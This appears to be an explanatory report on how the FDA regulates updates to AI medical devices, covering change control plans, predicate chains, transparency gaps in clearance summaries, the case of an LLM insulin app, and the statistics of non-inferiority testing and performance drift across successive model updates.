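The FDA recommends that a plan contain a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test and meant to maintain or improve safety or effectiveness. It gives three examples of suitable changes: better measured performance through retraining on the same kind of data; new inputs, such as images from another make of scanner; and some changes in use, such as better results in a patient group for which the maker previously had too little data. Changes should generally stay within the device's indications for use, meaning the condition and patients for which its maker sells it. The FDA may allow narrow exceptions, such as naming an additional compatible device.

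A plan can also cover models that each hospital adapts and models that learn continuously. The maker must state whether people or software will make each change, how often changes will happen, and whether every customer will get the same version. For local versions, it must also explain which local conditions justify a change. The FDA says it will consider plans for automatic updates but does not promise to accept them, and it suggests that makers limit how far those updates can go.

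The pass mark a maker sets matters more than the change it makes. The FDA asks makers to compare each new version with the original device and with the last modified version. On today's scans, the retrained bleed detector would easily pass both comparisons and still fall short of the original's result at clearance. A plan can reveal that shortfall only if it also sets a fixed pass mark.

Suppose the maker sets the minimum sensitivity for an updated model at 87%, three points below the original result. An estimate of 88% is not enough by itself, because it might be high by chance. For the lower end of its 95% confidence interval to stay above 87%, the test set would need about 4,000 confirmed bleeds. Few makers could collect that many for each update, so their plans may tend to allow a larger drop or compare the new version with the old one.

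### What users should learn about an update

Almost all of the FDA's labeling advice for devices with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) is nonbinding, although section 515C allows the agency to make labeling a condition of a particular plan. The label should state that the device uses machine learning and has an authorized PCCP, so that users know an update may alter its performance, inputs or use. After an update, the maker should revise the label to describe the change, the data behind it, the device's current performance and how users will hear about changes. The label may leave out trade secrets. It should not describe planned changes that are not yet in the available version, because that would mislead users.

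A hospital whose device has a PCCP could therefore receive much of the information in the update notices that Colorado excuses, along with performance figures that Colorado does not require. The 2017 advice on changes that need no new 510(k) does not include a recommendation to tell users about them, so a hospital may know more about an update made under a PCCP than about one the maker released on its own judgment.

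### When an update fails its own test

Each plan should state that if a new version misses its pass marks and the maker cannot resolve the failure, the maker will record the failure and not release the version. Hospitals using the detector would then keep the old version. The maker could also submit the new version in an ordinary 510(k) and try to persuade the FDA that it is good enough.

The FDA allows one exception. If the maker investigates a failed test and finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan, it may test again. This makes sense if, for example, a software fault corrupted the test scans. But the maker itself conducts the investigation, and each extra attempt gives a weak model another chance to pass by luck.

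Releasing a version that failed testing, or skipping a step in the protocol, departs from the plan, so the maker would probably need a new 510(k) first. Without one, the device would generally count as adulterated and misbranded, two violations for which the FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction. A maker can depart from the plan even when the results are good. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, the maker of ventilator software retrains its model as planned but has to use a different reference standard, the method for deciding what the right answer was. Because the plan didn't include that method, the maker must file a new 510(k).

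### A patient monitor inside and outside its plan

One hypothetical device in the FDA's guidance is intensive care software that reads signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its PCCP allows the maker to retrain it to reduce false alarms, provided that sensitivity stays within a non-inferiority margin of the original device's. The FDA leaves the figures blank, so suppose that the original catches 92% of unstable episodes and the margin is three percentage points.

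The maker collects data and retrains the model as the protocol requires. False alarms fall significantly, and the tests show statistically that sensitivity is at least 89%. The maker can release this version without a new submission. It updates the label, informs users and documents the change. Out of 1,000 unstable episodes, the original would have missed 80, and a version with 89% sensitivity would miss 110. The FDA accepted that possible loss when it authorized the plan. The tradeoff may be worthwhile, since nurses who hear fewer false alarms may respond faster to real ones, but it could still lower sensitivity, the measure most directly tied to missed emergencies.

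In the FDA's second scenario, the maker retrains the model to improve sensitivity. Sensitivity and the false alarm rate stay the same, but the maker notices that the model can now predict instability before it begins and wants to advertise this. That claim requires a new 510(k), because the plan covers only detection and contains no methods for testing a forecast. A hospital would need to know how early the warnings come and how often they are wrong, and the original tests measured neither.

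Whether a changed model needs a new review depends on what the maker planned and claims, which can have little to do with how much the model changed. Retraining may have altered as many parameters in the first case as in the second. The FDA's example does not address a maker that did not mention the new ability, a case that would be harder to assess.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under a plan that the FDA had authorized through the De Novo route. The update was to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The new version had to meet the same statistical targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original, and its subgroup results had to be non-inferior to the previous version's. Fixed overall targets prevent performance from gradually falling below a set level,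 but they still allow a new version to score lower than the original if it meets them.

### Which version a later device must match

Updates under a plan could also affect other companies' products, because any cleared device can become a predicate. When a maker names a predicate that has a PCCP, section 515C(c) requires it to compare its device with the predicate as the FDA cleared or approved it, before any changes under the plan. This rule is in the statute, so the FDA cannot drop it by revising its guidance.

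Suppose the bleed detector had a plan, and its current version catches 88% of bleeds where the cleared version caught 90%. A rival must show that its device is equivalent to the 90% version. Otherwise it could compare its device with a model whose test results no FDA reviewer had examined, and the small losses permitted to each company could add up from one device to the next.

The rule also causes a problem when updates succeed. If the detector had improved from 90% to 95% under its plan, the rival would still need only to match the 90% version. The FDA would be comparing the rival with a version that hospitals had already replaced with a better one.

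The protection is also temporary, because the updated device can serve as a predicate once the FDA clears a later 510(k) that includes the updates. The maker of the detector might file such a 510(k) for an unrelated reason, such as a new feature. The FDA would expect a summary of the earlier updates and of the device's current performance, but it does not intend to review again whether changes made under the plan were adequate. Reviewers could object to the current performance, but an 88% version could still become a valid predicate after a review that mostly concerned something else.

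### How many devices have a plan, and how much of it is public

Most AI devices do not have a PCCP. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* examined 168 devices from 2024 and found PCCPs for 28 (16.7%), 15 of them radiology devices. Innolitics counted a similar share, 14%, for the second quarter of 2026. The two counts may have used different methods, but they don't suggest rapid growth. The share among all AI devices on the market is presumably lower, since many reached the market before Congress passed section 515C.

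Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, that most device makers do not use these plans. They called this a "missed opportunity" to improve device performance, according to Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. However, *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* interprets the FDA's refusal in April 2026 to exempt radiology software from review as reaffirming that plans are the agency's preferred way to manage changes.

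Makers may have good reasons not to include a plan. They have to write it before they know what will go wrong, and changing it generally requires a new submission. If the FDA and the maker can't agree on a plan during review, the maker can withdraw it and the agency may still clear the device. A maker in a hurry can drop the plan and use the FDA's 2017 guidance to decide later whether each update needs a new submission. Counts of plans don't show how often makers use them, because makers document each update in their own files.

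The public does not see the whole plan. The FDA recommends that a device's public summary cover the planned changes, the test methods, the performance requirements and how users will hear about updates, without revealing trade secrets. Some makers file a 510(k) statement instead of a summary, so anyone who wants the details must ask the company. Even a fairly detailed summary can omit important numbers. The summary for UpDoc, a diabetes app, gives no upper limit for the maximum insulin dose that a doctor can set, although the plan allows that maximum to change.

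The EU's AI Act has a similar exception for planned changes. A high-risk AI system needs a new conformity assessment, the EU's check that a product meets its rules, after any "substantial modification", unless the provider defined and documented the change in the first assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the act does not specify how detailed the description must be, and that "substantial modification" has no direct equivalent in the EU's separate Medical Device Regulation. A pending reform would add PCCPs to that regulation, but according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, they would help only with changes a maker can foresee when it applies, which makers of innovative AI devices often cannot. Under an amendment passed in 2026, the AI Act's high-risk duties do not start until December 2027 at the earliest (*One Checkpoint, Many Runs*,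 2026). For AI in products that other EU law already regulates, such as medical devices, they start on August 2, 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

### Replacing the language model in UpDoc

UpDoc's app shows how hard it can be to tell whether a change needs a new review when a device combines two kinds of software. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the FDA cleared the app on December 23, 2025, and the company announced the clearance the following June. UpDoc describes it as the first cleared medical software with a large language model that patients use directly. Adults with type 2 diabetes tell the app about their blood sugar, meals and symptoms, by voice or text, and it gives them insulin instructions.

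A doctor sets the starting and maximum doses, the blood sugar targets and the rules for adjusting insulin. According to Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, a fixed algorithm then calculates the dose, while the language model handles the conversation. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* similarly concluded, from the public file and a company patent, that the app turns conversation into structured data, which a clinical protocol then uses.

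The clearance file for UpDoc treats the app largely as a dose calculator. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists d-Nav, an earlier insulin management system, as the predicate and marks clinical studies "Not applicable". The evidence consists of documentation of the software and its testing, along with usability studies with patients and clinicians. The summary mentions a "Conversation Service" but not a language model.

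UpDoc has a PCCP. The summary refers to six categories of change but lists five: default values and clinical definitions, insulin products, dosing features, the user interface, and new ways of entering data. The number six is probably an error, since another passage also names five. The plan is broad in some respects, letting UpDoc add dosing for meals without a new submission as long as the dosing logic remains deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produce the same dose. UpDoc must also pass every automated test, and data from a new source must match manually entered values exactly.

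If UpDoc replaced its language model with a newer one, none of the five categories would cover the change. The closest is new ways of entering data, which includes voice commands, but a patient who already talks to the app would still be entering data by voice, with a different model interpreting the words. Unless the unpublished part of the plan covers the replacement, UpDoc would have to go back to the regulation on significant changes and decide for itself whether the change needs a new FDA review.

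The fixed algorithm protects patients from a model that invents doses, but not from one that records a patient's reading incorrectly. If a patient reports a reading of 115 and the new model records 150, the algorithm will correctly apply the doctor's rules to the wrong number and may recommend too much insulin. The app would reduce this danger by averaging several readings and capping the result at the doctor's maximum dose. Under the 2017 advice, UpDoc would ask whether these safeguards already control the risk of serious harm. If they do, UpDoc could probably record the change and release it. If the new model makes errors that the safeguards do not catch, UpDoc would need a new 510(k).

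In one of the FDA's 2017 examples, a patient monitor uses another company's blood oxygen sensor, and that company releases a new version. The new sensor collects and processes data to the same specifications as the old one, and the monitor's maker needs no new 510(k) after adjusting its software to recognize it. UpDoc's case is not the same, because a new language model may interpret the same sentence differently. UpDoc could not assume that the replacement was equivalent without testing it.

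UpDoc could have avoided the question by putting the replacement in its plan, with a test on patient conversations that the developers had never used. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that a 2026 FDA discussion paper on generative AI devices raises the idea of rerunning benchmarks after a modification. Such a test would be hard to make large enough. If the new model recorded every reading correctly in 300 test conversations, its true error rate could still be almost 1%, at 95% confidence. For a patient who reports one reading a day, that would mean three or four wrong entries a year. UpDoc would need about 3,000 conversations without an error to lower that possible rate to 0.1%, or roughly one wrong entry every three years.

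## What the clearance files show was tested

To judge whether an update has made a device better or worse, a hospital needs to know how well the cleared version performed. Unless the maker shares that information, the main source is the public summary that the FDA posts with its decision. Several research teams have reviewed many of these summaries to learn how makers tested their AI devices, on which patients and against which predicates.

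A summary contains only a fraction of what the reviewers saw. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that summaries average 11 pages and that the shortest is three. The full submission often runs to thousands of pages, according to the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Enabled Medical Devices* (2023), an earlier edition of its device list. The agency adds that makers write most of the summaries and include what they consider important. Reviewers can therefore examine a maker's test that is never mentioned publicly. When a summary lacks a result, outsiders cannot check the device's performance, but the gap does not mean that nobody tested it.

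### How many makers reported a clinical study

In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) reviewed the summaries of all 903 devices on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices at the end of August 2024. They recorded whether each summary described a clinical performance study, the study's design, the device's accuracy and whether there was information by sex and age. Makers of 505 devices (56%) reported such a study, makers of 218 (24%) stated that they had not done one, and makers of 180 (20%) did not say.

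Incomplete reporting cannot explain the gap for those 218 devices, but they may still have been tested. About a quarter of the 903 combine software with a physical device. A company that uses AI to sharpen the images from its scanner can learn a good deal by scanning test objects of known shape. But measuring how often a program misses a disease requires cases with confirmed diagnoses.

Li and colleagues reached a similar figure by another method. They used a language model, GPT-4.1, to check 1,227 summaries of devices authorized up to July 2025 for clinical testing, and found it in 54%. The model's results on clinical testing matched those of human readers about 81% of the time, so the estimate is rough. Devices with clinical testing tended to go longer before anyone reported a problem to the FDA.

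The model found tests of the program with its human user in only 27% of summaries. These tests matter for updates because a radiologist may start to dismiss true alarms if a new version raises more false ones, and a test of the software alone will not reveal this.

Updates that go back to the FDA may undergo less testing than new products. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* compares 61 devices that went through a conventional 510(k) with seven changed devices that went through a Special 510(k). According to the article, makers reported no clinical testing for about 20% of the conventional group and four of the seven changed devices, relying instead on technical or clinical similarity to the predicate. Seven devices are too few to establish a rate, but similarity of design is weak evidence of how a retrained model performs.

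### How much the studies could show

Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 691 devices that the FDA authorized between September 1995 and July 2023. They checked each device's FDA summary for study design, accuracy figures, safety assessments and separate results for groups of patients, and they searched for related publications. Only 368 summaries reported a study design, and six of those described a randomized trial. Of the 305 that reported the timing of data collection, 252 described only retrospective data, meaning records that already existed.

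Retrospective tests suit software that changes, because a maker can run the old and new versions on the same stored scans and compare the results. But someone chose the cases, and the collection may leave out blurred scans, uncommon scanners or patients whose diagnosis remained unclear. Retrospective tests also cannot show what doctors do with the program's output.

The share of summaries that mention prospective data, which a maker collects specifically for testing as patients are treated, stayed near 10% throughout the period Li and colleagues studied. The share that mention more than one test site rose from about 20% to more than half. This is an improvement because performance can vary between hospitals, but the number of sites is usually still small. Lin and colleagues found 127 summaries that gave the number of sites, and the median was four.

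Many of the samples are also small. Lin and colleagues found a sample size in 323 summaries, with a median of 300 and a range of five to 374,160. If the maker of the bleed detector had tested it on 300 scans, 150 of them with a bleed, and it had caught 135 of those, its measured sensitivity would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 84% to 94%. A hospital that later measured a sensitivity of 84% could not tell from the file whether the device had deteriorated or had never been as good as 90%.

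Few studies follow patients to see whether a device helped them. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for registered trials of every AI device authorized through December 5, 2025, and found them for 34 devices. Three of those trials measured outcomes such as death, serious illness or hospital readmission.

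The true number of trials must be higher than 34. The team found registrations through links on the FDA's summary pages, so it missed unregistered company studies, and Windecker and colleagues had already counted 53 prospective or randomized studies among fewer devices. The finding about outcomes is firmer, because Lin and colleagues also found patient outcomes in only three summaries. A 510(k) does not generally require outcome data, because the device only has to match its predicate.

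### Which results the public can see

A hospital would most want to know the sensitivity of a program that detects disease. Lin and colleagues found sensitivity reported in 24% of summaries. The comparable share was 20% in the audit by Windecker and colleagues and 32% among the 168 devices authorized in 2024, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. Some of these gaps are reasonable. A program that outlines organs before radiotherapy has no sensitivity in the usual sense, so its maker would report how closely the outlines match an expert's.

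Most of the accuracy figures that makers did publish were above 80%. A few devices had a high area under the curve (AUC) but very low sensitivity or specificity (the share of healthy patients the program correctly clears). AUC measures how well a program ranks diseased cases above healthy ones across all possible alarm thresholds. A program can rank cases well and still miss many diseased ones if its maker sets the threshold too high. An update that changes only the threshold would not change the AUC, so a hospital that knew only the AUC would not see the update's effect.

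Even a published sensitivity is hard to interpret without knowing how the maker decided which patients had the disease. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Youssef, Fronk and colleagues (2024) searched the summaries, product pages and publications for 98 radiology programs that help to triage, detect or diagnose disease, cleared between May 2018 and October 2023. The makers of 56 programs did not define the correct answer, and the makers of 27 cited expert judgment without giving the experts' qualifications. Seven makers used biopsy results. None published the instructions its experts followed to label the images. A hospital that wanted to repeat the original test on an updated version would often not know which cases to count as disease.

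Information about the patients tested is scarce but becoming more common. Lin and colleagues found separate results for at least one patient group, most often by sex, in 2.5% of summaries from before 2021 and 19% of later ones. In 2024, makers gave the race or ethnicity of the people tested for 15.5% of devices, up from 3.6% in an earlier review of 692 devices. Published studies often omit these details too. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* covers 545 validation studies of radiology products, only 77 of which gave both the number of patients in a group and the results for that group. Without baseline results for women or older patients, nobody outside the company and the FDA can tell whether retraining narrowed or widened a gap between groups.

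Reporting has improved only in some respects. In the audit by Lin and colleagues, the share of summaries that included safety assessment results fell from 37% before 2021 to 13% afterwards. Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, searched 1,105 summaries from 2021 through 2025 for evidence on six qualities, including fairness, robustness and traceability. Evidence on fairness became more common, but summaries did not become more likely to cover at least three of the six qualities over the five years.

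Traceability matters most for a changing model because it covers records of data and model versions, activity logs and continuing evaluation. Salih and colleagues found evidence of it in 43 of 1,105 summaries, or about 4%. They report 8.3% because they excluded 586 summaries that had no relevant evidence on any of the six qualities. The FDA's quality rules require makers to keep many such records, so the low figure probably reflects what makers publish more than what they do.

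### Predicates without AI

Because a 510(k) is a comparison, the choice of predicate affects what the test results mean. Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023), in *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices*, traced the chains of predicates behind AI devices cleared from 2019 through 2021. More than a third of the devices had a non-AI device as their immediate predicate. For certain hematology and radiology devices, the most recent predicate with an AI component dated from 2001, and for certain cardiovascular devices from 2008.

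The pattern had changed little by 2024. Makers of that year's 510(k) devices named 141 different primary predicates, and 50 of them (35%) were not on the FDA's AI list. The list is incomplete, so some of the 50 may contain AI. The median predicate had been on the market for 2.2 years, and the oldest dated from 2006. These ages cover only the predicates that makers named, and a two-year-old predicate may itself have been cleared by comparison with a much older device.

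Legal scholar Kim (2026) argues in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* that such comparisons make no sense, because a machine-learning model is a set of statistical relationships and Congress wrote the device law for physical objects. Kim also describes 510(k) as "specifically designed to eliminate requirements for safety and efficacy testing". That goes too far, since makers of more than half of AI devices reported clinical studies. The comparisons can also work better than Kim allows, because reviewers can compare what two products do without comparing how they do it. If one program outlines a tumor automatically and an older one helps a technician outline it by hand, reviewers can check both outlines against an expert's.

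Kim's objection is stronger for updates. A maker can show that its AI model and the predicate perform equally well on the day of the test. But the predicate is an older program that does the same thing for every patient until someone rewrites its code, so its history doesn't help predict how the AI model's errors might shift after retraining.

### Chains that cross from one disease to another

Muehlematter and colleagues also found that, especially in radiology, the task of the AI often changed along the chain. Youssef and colleagues mapped one such chain, which led from breast cancer to heart disease in two steps:

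| Device | Route to market | What it helps to assess | Predicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuantX | De Novo, 2017 (DEN170022) | Breast lesions | None |
| Koios DS for Breast | 510(k), filed in 2019 (K190442) | Breast lesions on ultrasound | QuantX |
| EchoGo Pro | 510(k), cleared in December 2020 (K201555) | Coronary artery disease on ultrasound | Koios DS for Breast |

The FDA's decision on QuantX created a device type for software that assesses lesions suspicious of cancer, not limited to the breast or to one kind of image. Koios covers the same organ and disease as QuantX. EchoGo Pro uses ultrasound, as Koios does, but for a different organ and for coronary artery disease, which is not a cancer. As with TRIOS Dx, the FDA had to describe the intended use broadly to accept the devices as equivalent.

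A predicate doesn't set a useful standard of performance for a device that detects a different disease. Suppose Koios caught 95% of breast cancers and EchoGo Pro caught 85% of coronary disease cases. The ten-point difference would not show whether EchoGo Pro was good enough, because the diseases, the patients and the harm from a missed case all differ. Reviewers would have to judge the 85% on other grounds. The evidence that EchoGo Pro detects heart disease had to come from its own tests, and the same is true of any later version.

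OsteoDetect, a program for finding bone fractures that the FDA authorized through De Novo in 2018, has a similar line of descendants. It was the predicate for Transpara, which is used to find breast cancer on mammograms. Transpara then became the most common predicate for later breast programs and also led to one for prostate cancer. In the study by Youssef and colleagues, 25 diagnostic programs descend from either QuantX or OsteoDetect, and 17 of them are for the breast.

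Youssef and colleagues found no mismatch in the other 73 programs, which triage scans or mark possible findings without diagnosing them. That result depends on how broadly one defines a program's function. Aidoc's BriefCase is one of the triage programs, but *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices*, a review of products for intensive care, lists it among three devices whose predicates were for different conditions, body structures and types of image.

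A change of body part is still uncommon. Li and colleagues' language model identified one in 16% of summaries. It identified some change in intended use or clinical application in 30%, though its answers on that point matched those of human readers only 70% of the time. The 30% includes modest changes, such as extending a mammography program to a newer type of breast X-ray. Changes to the algorithm or software features were more common, at 66%.

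### The Institute of Medicine's objection and the FDA's reply

The debate over whether equivalence can establish safety predates most AI devices. At the FDA's request, the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advises the US government on health, reviewed the 510(k) process. In *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), its committee concluded that Congress had not designed the process to determine whether a device is safe and effective. The 1976 law let devices already on sale stay on the market, mostly without review, and let new devices join them by showing they were equivalent. If nobody had assessed the first device in a chain, equivalence to it could not establish that any later device was safe.

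The committee advised the FDA to replace the 510(k) process rather than keep trying to repair it. The new process would assess safety and effectiveness before sale and keep checking them afterwards. The committee did not claim that cleared devices were generally dangerous. Jeffrey Shuren, who then ran the FDA's device center, replied that the agency did not think 510(k) should be eliminated but was open to proposals for improving it.

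Part of the committee's objection does not apply to the radiology programs that Youssef and colleagues traced, because the FDA reviewed the first device in each chain on its own. Three of these devices went through De Novo review and one, RapidScreen, through premarket approval. But each review covered only that device's task, so the FDA's assessment of OsteoDetect on fractures could not show that Transpara finds breast cancer.

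In its 2023 device list, the FDA states that every listed device passed a "focused review of the devices' overall safety and effectiveness", including whether the study population was suitably diverse. The committee would have disputed this description, but it was concerned with what the law requires, while the FDA was describing what its reviewers do. The audit by Windecker and colleagues partly supports both, since more than half of the devices had a clinical study, which the law does not always require, while about a quarter reached the market without one.

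## How small losses can add up over many updates

A maker that tests a retrained model against its previous version avoids the trouble with predicates for other diseases, because both versions do the same job and can run on the same scans. But such a test usually allows a small loss in performance, and the test of the next version can allow another. Drug researchers met this problem first and named it *bio-creep*. *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?* (Beryl and Vach, 2011) describes a cycle in which a slightly inferior treatment becomes the standard that the next generation of trials must match.

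### What a non-inferiority test permits

No test can prove that two versions perform identically, because a finite set of patients always leaves some uncertainty. Testers therefore choose a non-inferiority margin, ε, and check whether the data rule out a loss that large. Let D be the new version's true sensitivity minus the old version's, on the same patients. The tester starts by presuming that the new version is unacceptable, meaning D ≤ −ε, and gives up that presumption only if

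D̂ − 1.96σ > −ε

D̂ is the measured difference, and σ is its standard error, the typical gap between D̂ and D due to chance. The left side is the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for D. A version whose true loss equals the margin passes 2.5% of the time, and one with a larger loss passes less often.

Suppose the margin is three percentage points and a new bleed detector scores one point below the old one. If the standard error is 0.8 points, the interval extends to a loss of 2.6 points, and the new version passes. If the standard error is 1.2 points, the interval extends to a loss of 3.4 points, and the new version fails with the same measured score. A pass is good evidence that the true loss is less than three points, but it could still be one or two.

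Drug regulators have a method for choosing the margin. According to *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, the tester should use whichever is narrower, a margin that preserves part of the older drug's effect, typically at least half, or the loss that doctors could accept on clinical grounds. Researchers may still set wide margins to avoid the time and cost of very large trials. Makers of AI devices have the same incentive when they propose a margin in a PCCP.

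A pass also depends on what the maker compared and how. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* notes that "not worse" is informative only if good evidence already supports the older treatment. The test cases must also be hard enough to separate a good version from a poor one. *Through the looking glass* explains that a trial that cannot tell effective treatments from ineffective ones may still find non-inferiority, because it shows no difference. If a maker tested two versions of a bleed detector only on large, obvious bleeds, both would catch nearly all of them, and the new version would pass even if it missed many small ones.

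### Six updates that each pass

Suppose the FDA cleared the bleed detector at a sensitivity of 0.90, the margin is 0.03, and each of six updates lowers the true sensitivity by 0.02. Suppose also that the maker can measure sensitivity exactly.

| Version | Sensitivity | Loss against previous version | Loss against original | Missed bleeds per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | – | – | 100 |
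| Update 1 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 120 |
| Update 2 | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 140 |
| Update 3 | 0.84 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 160 |
| Update 4 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 180 |
| Update 5 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 200 |
| Update 6 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 220 |

Every update passes against the previous version, yet the last one misses more than twice as many bleeds as the original. If each update were compared with the original instead, the second would fail, and the maker would have to stay at 0.88 until it had something better. If each comparison allows a loss of up to ε, comparing with the previous version allows a total loss of up to k × ε after k updates, while comparing with the original limits the total to ε.

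In a PCCP, the FDA asks for a comparison with the original device, which would stop the decline in the table at the second update. But each new 510(k) resets the reference, so six clearances in a row could produce the same decline if reviewers accepted a three-point loss each time and compared each version only with the last one cleared.

*A victim of its own progress* describes the usual remedy for drugs, which is to tie the margin at least partly to the original trials against placebo. Lonkar (2026) proposes another remedy, for software that modifies itself, in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*. The developer keeps a fixed reference version and can replace it only after a separate "bridge" test between the old reference and the new one. Each replacement then adds a known amount to the total permitted loss. If a maker changed its reference twice,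 with a bridge margin of one point each time, and then released an update with a margin of three points, the total permitted loss would be five points.

### What chance adds

Makers cannot measure sensitivity exactly, and how they handle the uncertainty matters a great deal. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) distinguishes three rules that people easily confuse. The table applies them to the declining detector. It assumes the maker tests each update on 1,000 new bleeds, and each update misses 4% of bleeds that the previous version caught but catches 2% that it missed.

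| Rule for releasing an update | Chance that one update passes | Chance that all six pass |
|---|---|---|
| Non-inferiority: the data rule out a three-point loss | 25% | About 1 in 3,800 |
| Measured result: the observed loss is three points or less | 90% | 54% |
| No detected harm: the data do not prove a loss above three points | 99.9% | 99.7% |

A maker that uses the third rule can benefit from a small test, because greater uncertainty makes a loss harder to prove. Testing more patient groups can also make bad updates easier to release. Testers usually demand stronger evidence when they run many tests at once, and under this rule that means stronger evidence of harm. In one simulation by Zhang and colleagues, an update slightly exceeded the permitted loss in one of 32 groups. The no-detected-harm rule released it in 99.7% of trials, while a proper non-inferiority test released it in 2.6%.

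The strict rule would usually stop the decline if the maker tried each update only once. If each attempt had a 25% chance of success, the maker would need four attempts on average to release one of the worse versions.

The same arithmetic applies at the margin itself. If a version that is worse by exactly the margin passes 2.5% of the time, the chance that at least one of 20 independent candidates passes is

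1 − 0.975²⁰ ≈ 0.40

With five candidates the chance is 12%, and with 50 it is 72%. These figures assume that the candidates' results are independent, but real candidates are often similar to each other, so the true chance would be lower. Banning retests of a failed version would not solve the problem, because the maker could train a slightly different version and test that instead.

The standard correction divides the permitted error among the attempts. With 20 candidates, each would have to pass at a significance level of 0.125% instead of 2.5%, which brings the overall chance of approving a harmful update back to about 2.5%. The maker would then need about 90% more test cases to keep the same chance of approving a good update. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidates that were all slightly worse than the tolerance allowed. The developer released a harmful update in 97.5% of trials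 without the correction and in 3.0% with it.

### Policies for approving a stream of updates

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied these problems together in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, soon after the FDA first proposed letting makers update AI software under an agreed plan. They treated approval as a long series of tests. A new version was acceptable if neither its sensitivity nor its specificity was more than five percentage points below the reference version's and at least one was higher. They compared six policies that differ mainly in which version they use as the reference.

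The table gives the average sensitivity of the model in use at the end of two of the simulations. In the first, each proposed version was a little worse on one measure and better by half as much on the other, so both measures gradually fell. In the second, the proposed versions improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and getting better.

| Policy | A new version must be acceptable against | Steady decline | Rise, then ups and downs |
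|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | No updates allowed | 0.788 | 0.697 |
| Blind | Nothing; every update goes out | No better than guessing | 0.711 |
| Reset | The current version | 0.715 | 0.801 |
| Baseline | The original version | 0.779 | 0.749 |
| BAC | Every version approved so far | 0.778 | 0.799 |
| BABR | Every version approved so far, with a looser error limit | 0.777 | 0.799 |

Bio-creep appeared consistently under the Reset policy, which lost about seven points each of sensitivity and specificity over roughly nine approvals. The Baseline policy prevented that decline but did badly in the second simulation, where the model improved by about ten points. Comparing candidates only with the original version protects the cleared level of performance but not later gains, so versions much worse than the improved model could still pass. The BAC and BABR policies did well in both simulations because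 they compared each candidate with the oldest approved version first, then with each later one, and stopped at the first failure.

Both policies also have mathematical guarantees. BAC stands for "bad approval count", the expected number of approvals, within a set period, of versions that are unacceptable against any earlier approved version. In the simulations, the BAC policy kept this count below 0.2 in any 15 rounds, or about one bad approval in 75 rounds. It gave each test a share of an error allowance and recovered that share once the test fell outside the 15-round window. BABR, for "bad approval and benchmark ratios", permits more errors after the maker has proved real improvements, so it suits a device that should get better on average and for which an occasional drop is tolerable.

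BAC and BABR both slow down good updates. In a third simulation, the developer retrained its model on accumulating data. Every policy that allowed updates ended with a sensitivity of about 0.95. But patients did better under the Blind policy, which averaged a sensitivity of 0.92 over the whole run, compared with about 0.83 under BAC and BABR.

### When makers reuse the same test cases

The figures so far apply only if each update is tested on new cases. Confirmed diagnoses are expensive, so a maker may want to test every candidate update on the same stored cases. Even if it never trains on those cases, it can gradually fit its model to them, because some changes will happen to suit the particular patients in the set, and the maker will keep those changes and build on them.

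*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022), by a team that included four FDA scientists, simulated a developer who tested 50 changes to a model on the same 100 cases, learning only whether each one passed. The initial model was the best possible, so no change could improve it. With no correction for reusing the test data, the developer got at least one inferior version approved in 75% of runs, although each test had an error level of 10%. By the end, the tests indicated that the model's AUC had risen by at least 0.02, when it had actually fallen by 0.025 on average.

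The team's method tells the developer only "approved" or "not approved" after each test. This limits how much the developer can learn about the cases and makes it possible to count the tests that could arise. Over 15 updates, the possible sequences of answers could lead to 32,767 different tests. Dividing the error allowance among all of them is safe but so strict that it rejects many good updates. To reduce this problem, the team lets an approved version's share of the allowance carry over to later tests. The developer can also describe in advance how it expects to update the model, and then needs less correction as long as its real updates stay close to that description.

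In a simulation with 15 updates and 800 test cases, the simple correction approved two updates on average and the most refined method approved 5.5, which raised the final AUC from 0.75 to 0.80. The methods ranked the same way on hospital records used to predict dangerously low blood pressure in intensive care. The most refined method needs a description similar to the retraining protocol in a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), so makers with a PCCP may already have much of what it requires.

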